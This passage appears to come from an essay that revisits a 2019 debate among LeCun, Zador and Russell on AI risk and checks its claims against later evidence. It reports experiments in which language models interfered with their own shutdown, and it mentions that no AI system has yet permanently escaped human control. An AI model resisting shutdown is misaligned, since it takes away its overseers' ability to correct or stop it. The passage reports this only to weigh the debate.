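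A few claims in the 2019 exchange have since become easier to check. The experiments in which language models interfered with their own shutdown count against LeCun and Zador's conclusion. LeCun also said in a 2022 interview that a machine trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. But LeCun also expected people to notice and correct bad side effects, and no known AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, though all of these systems have been less capable than the ones Russell was worried about.
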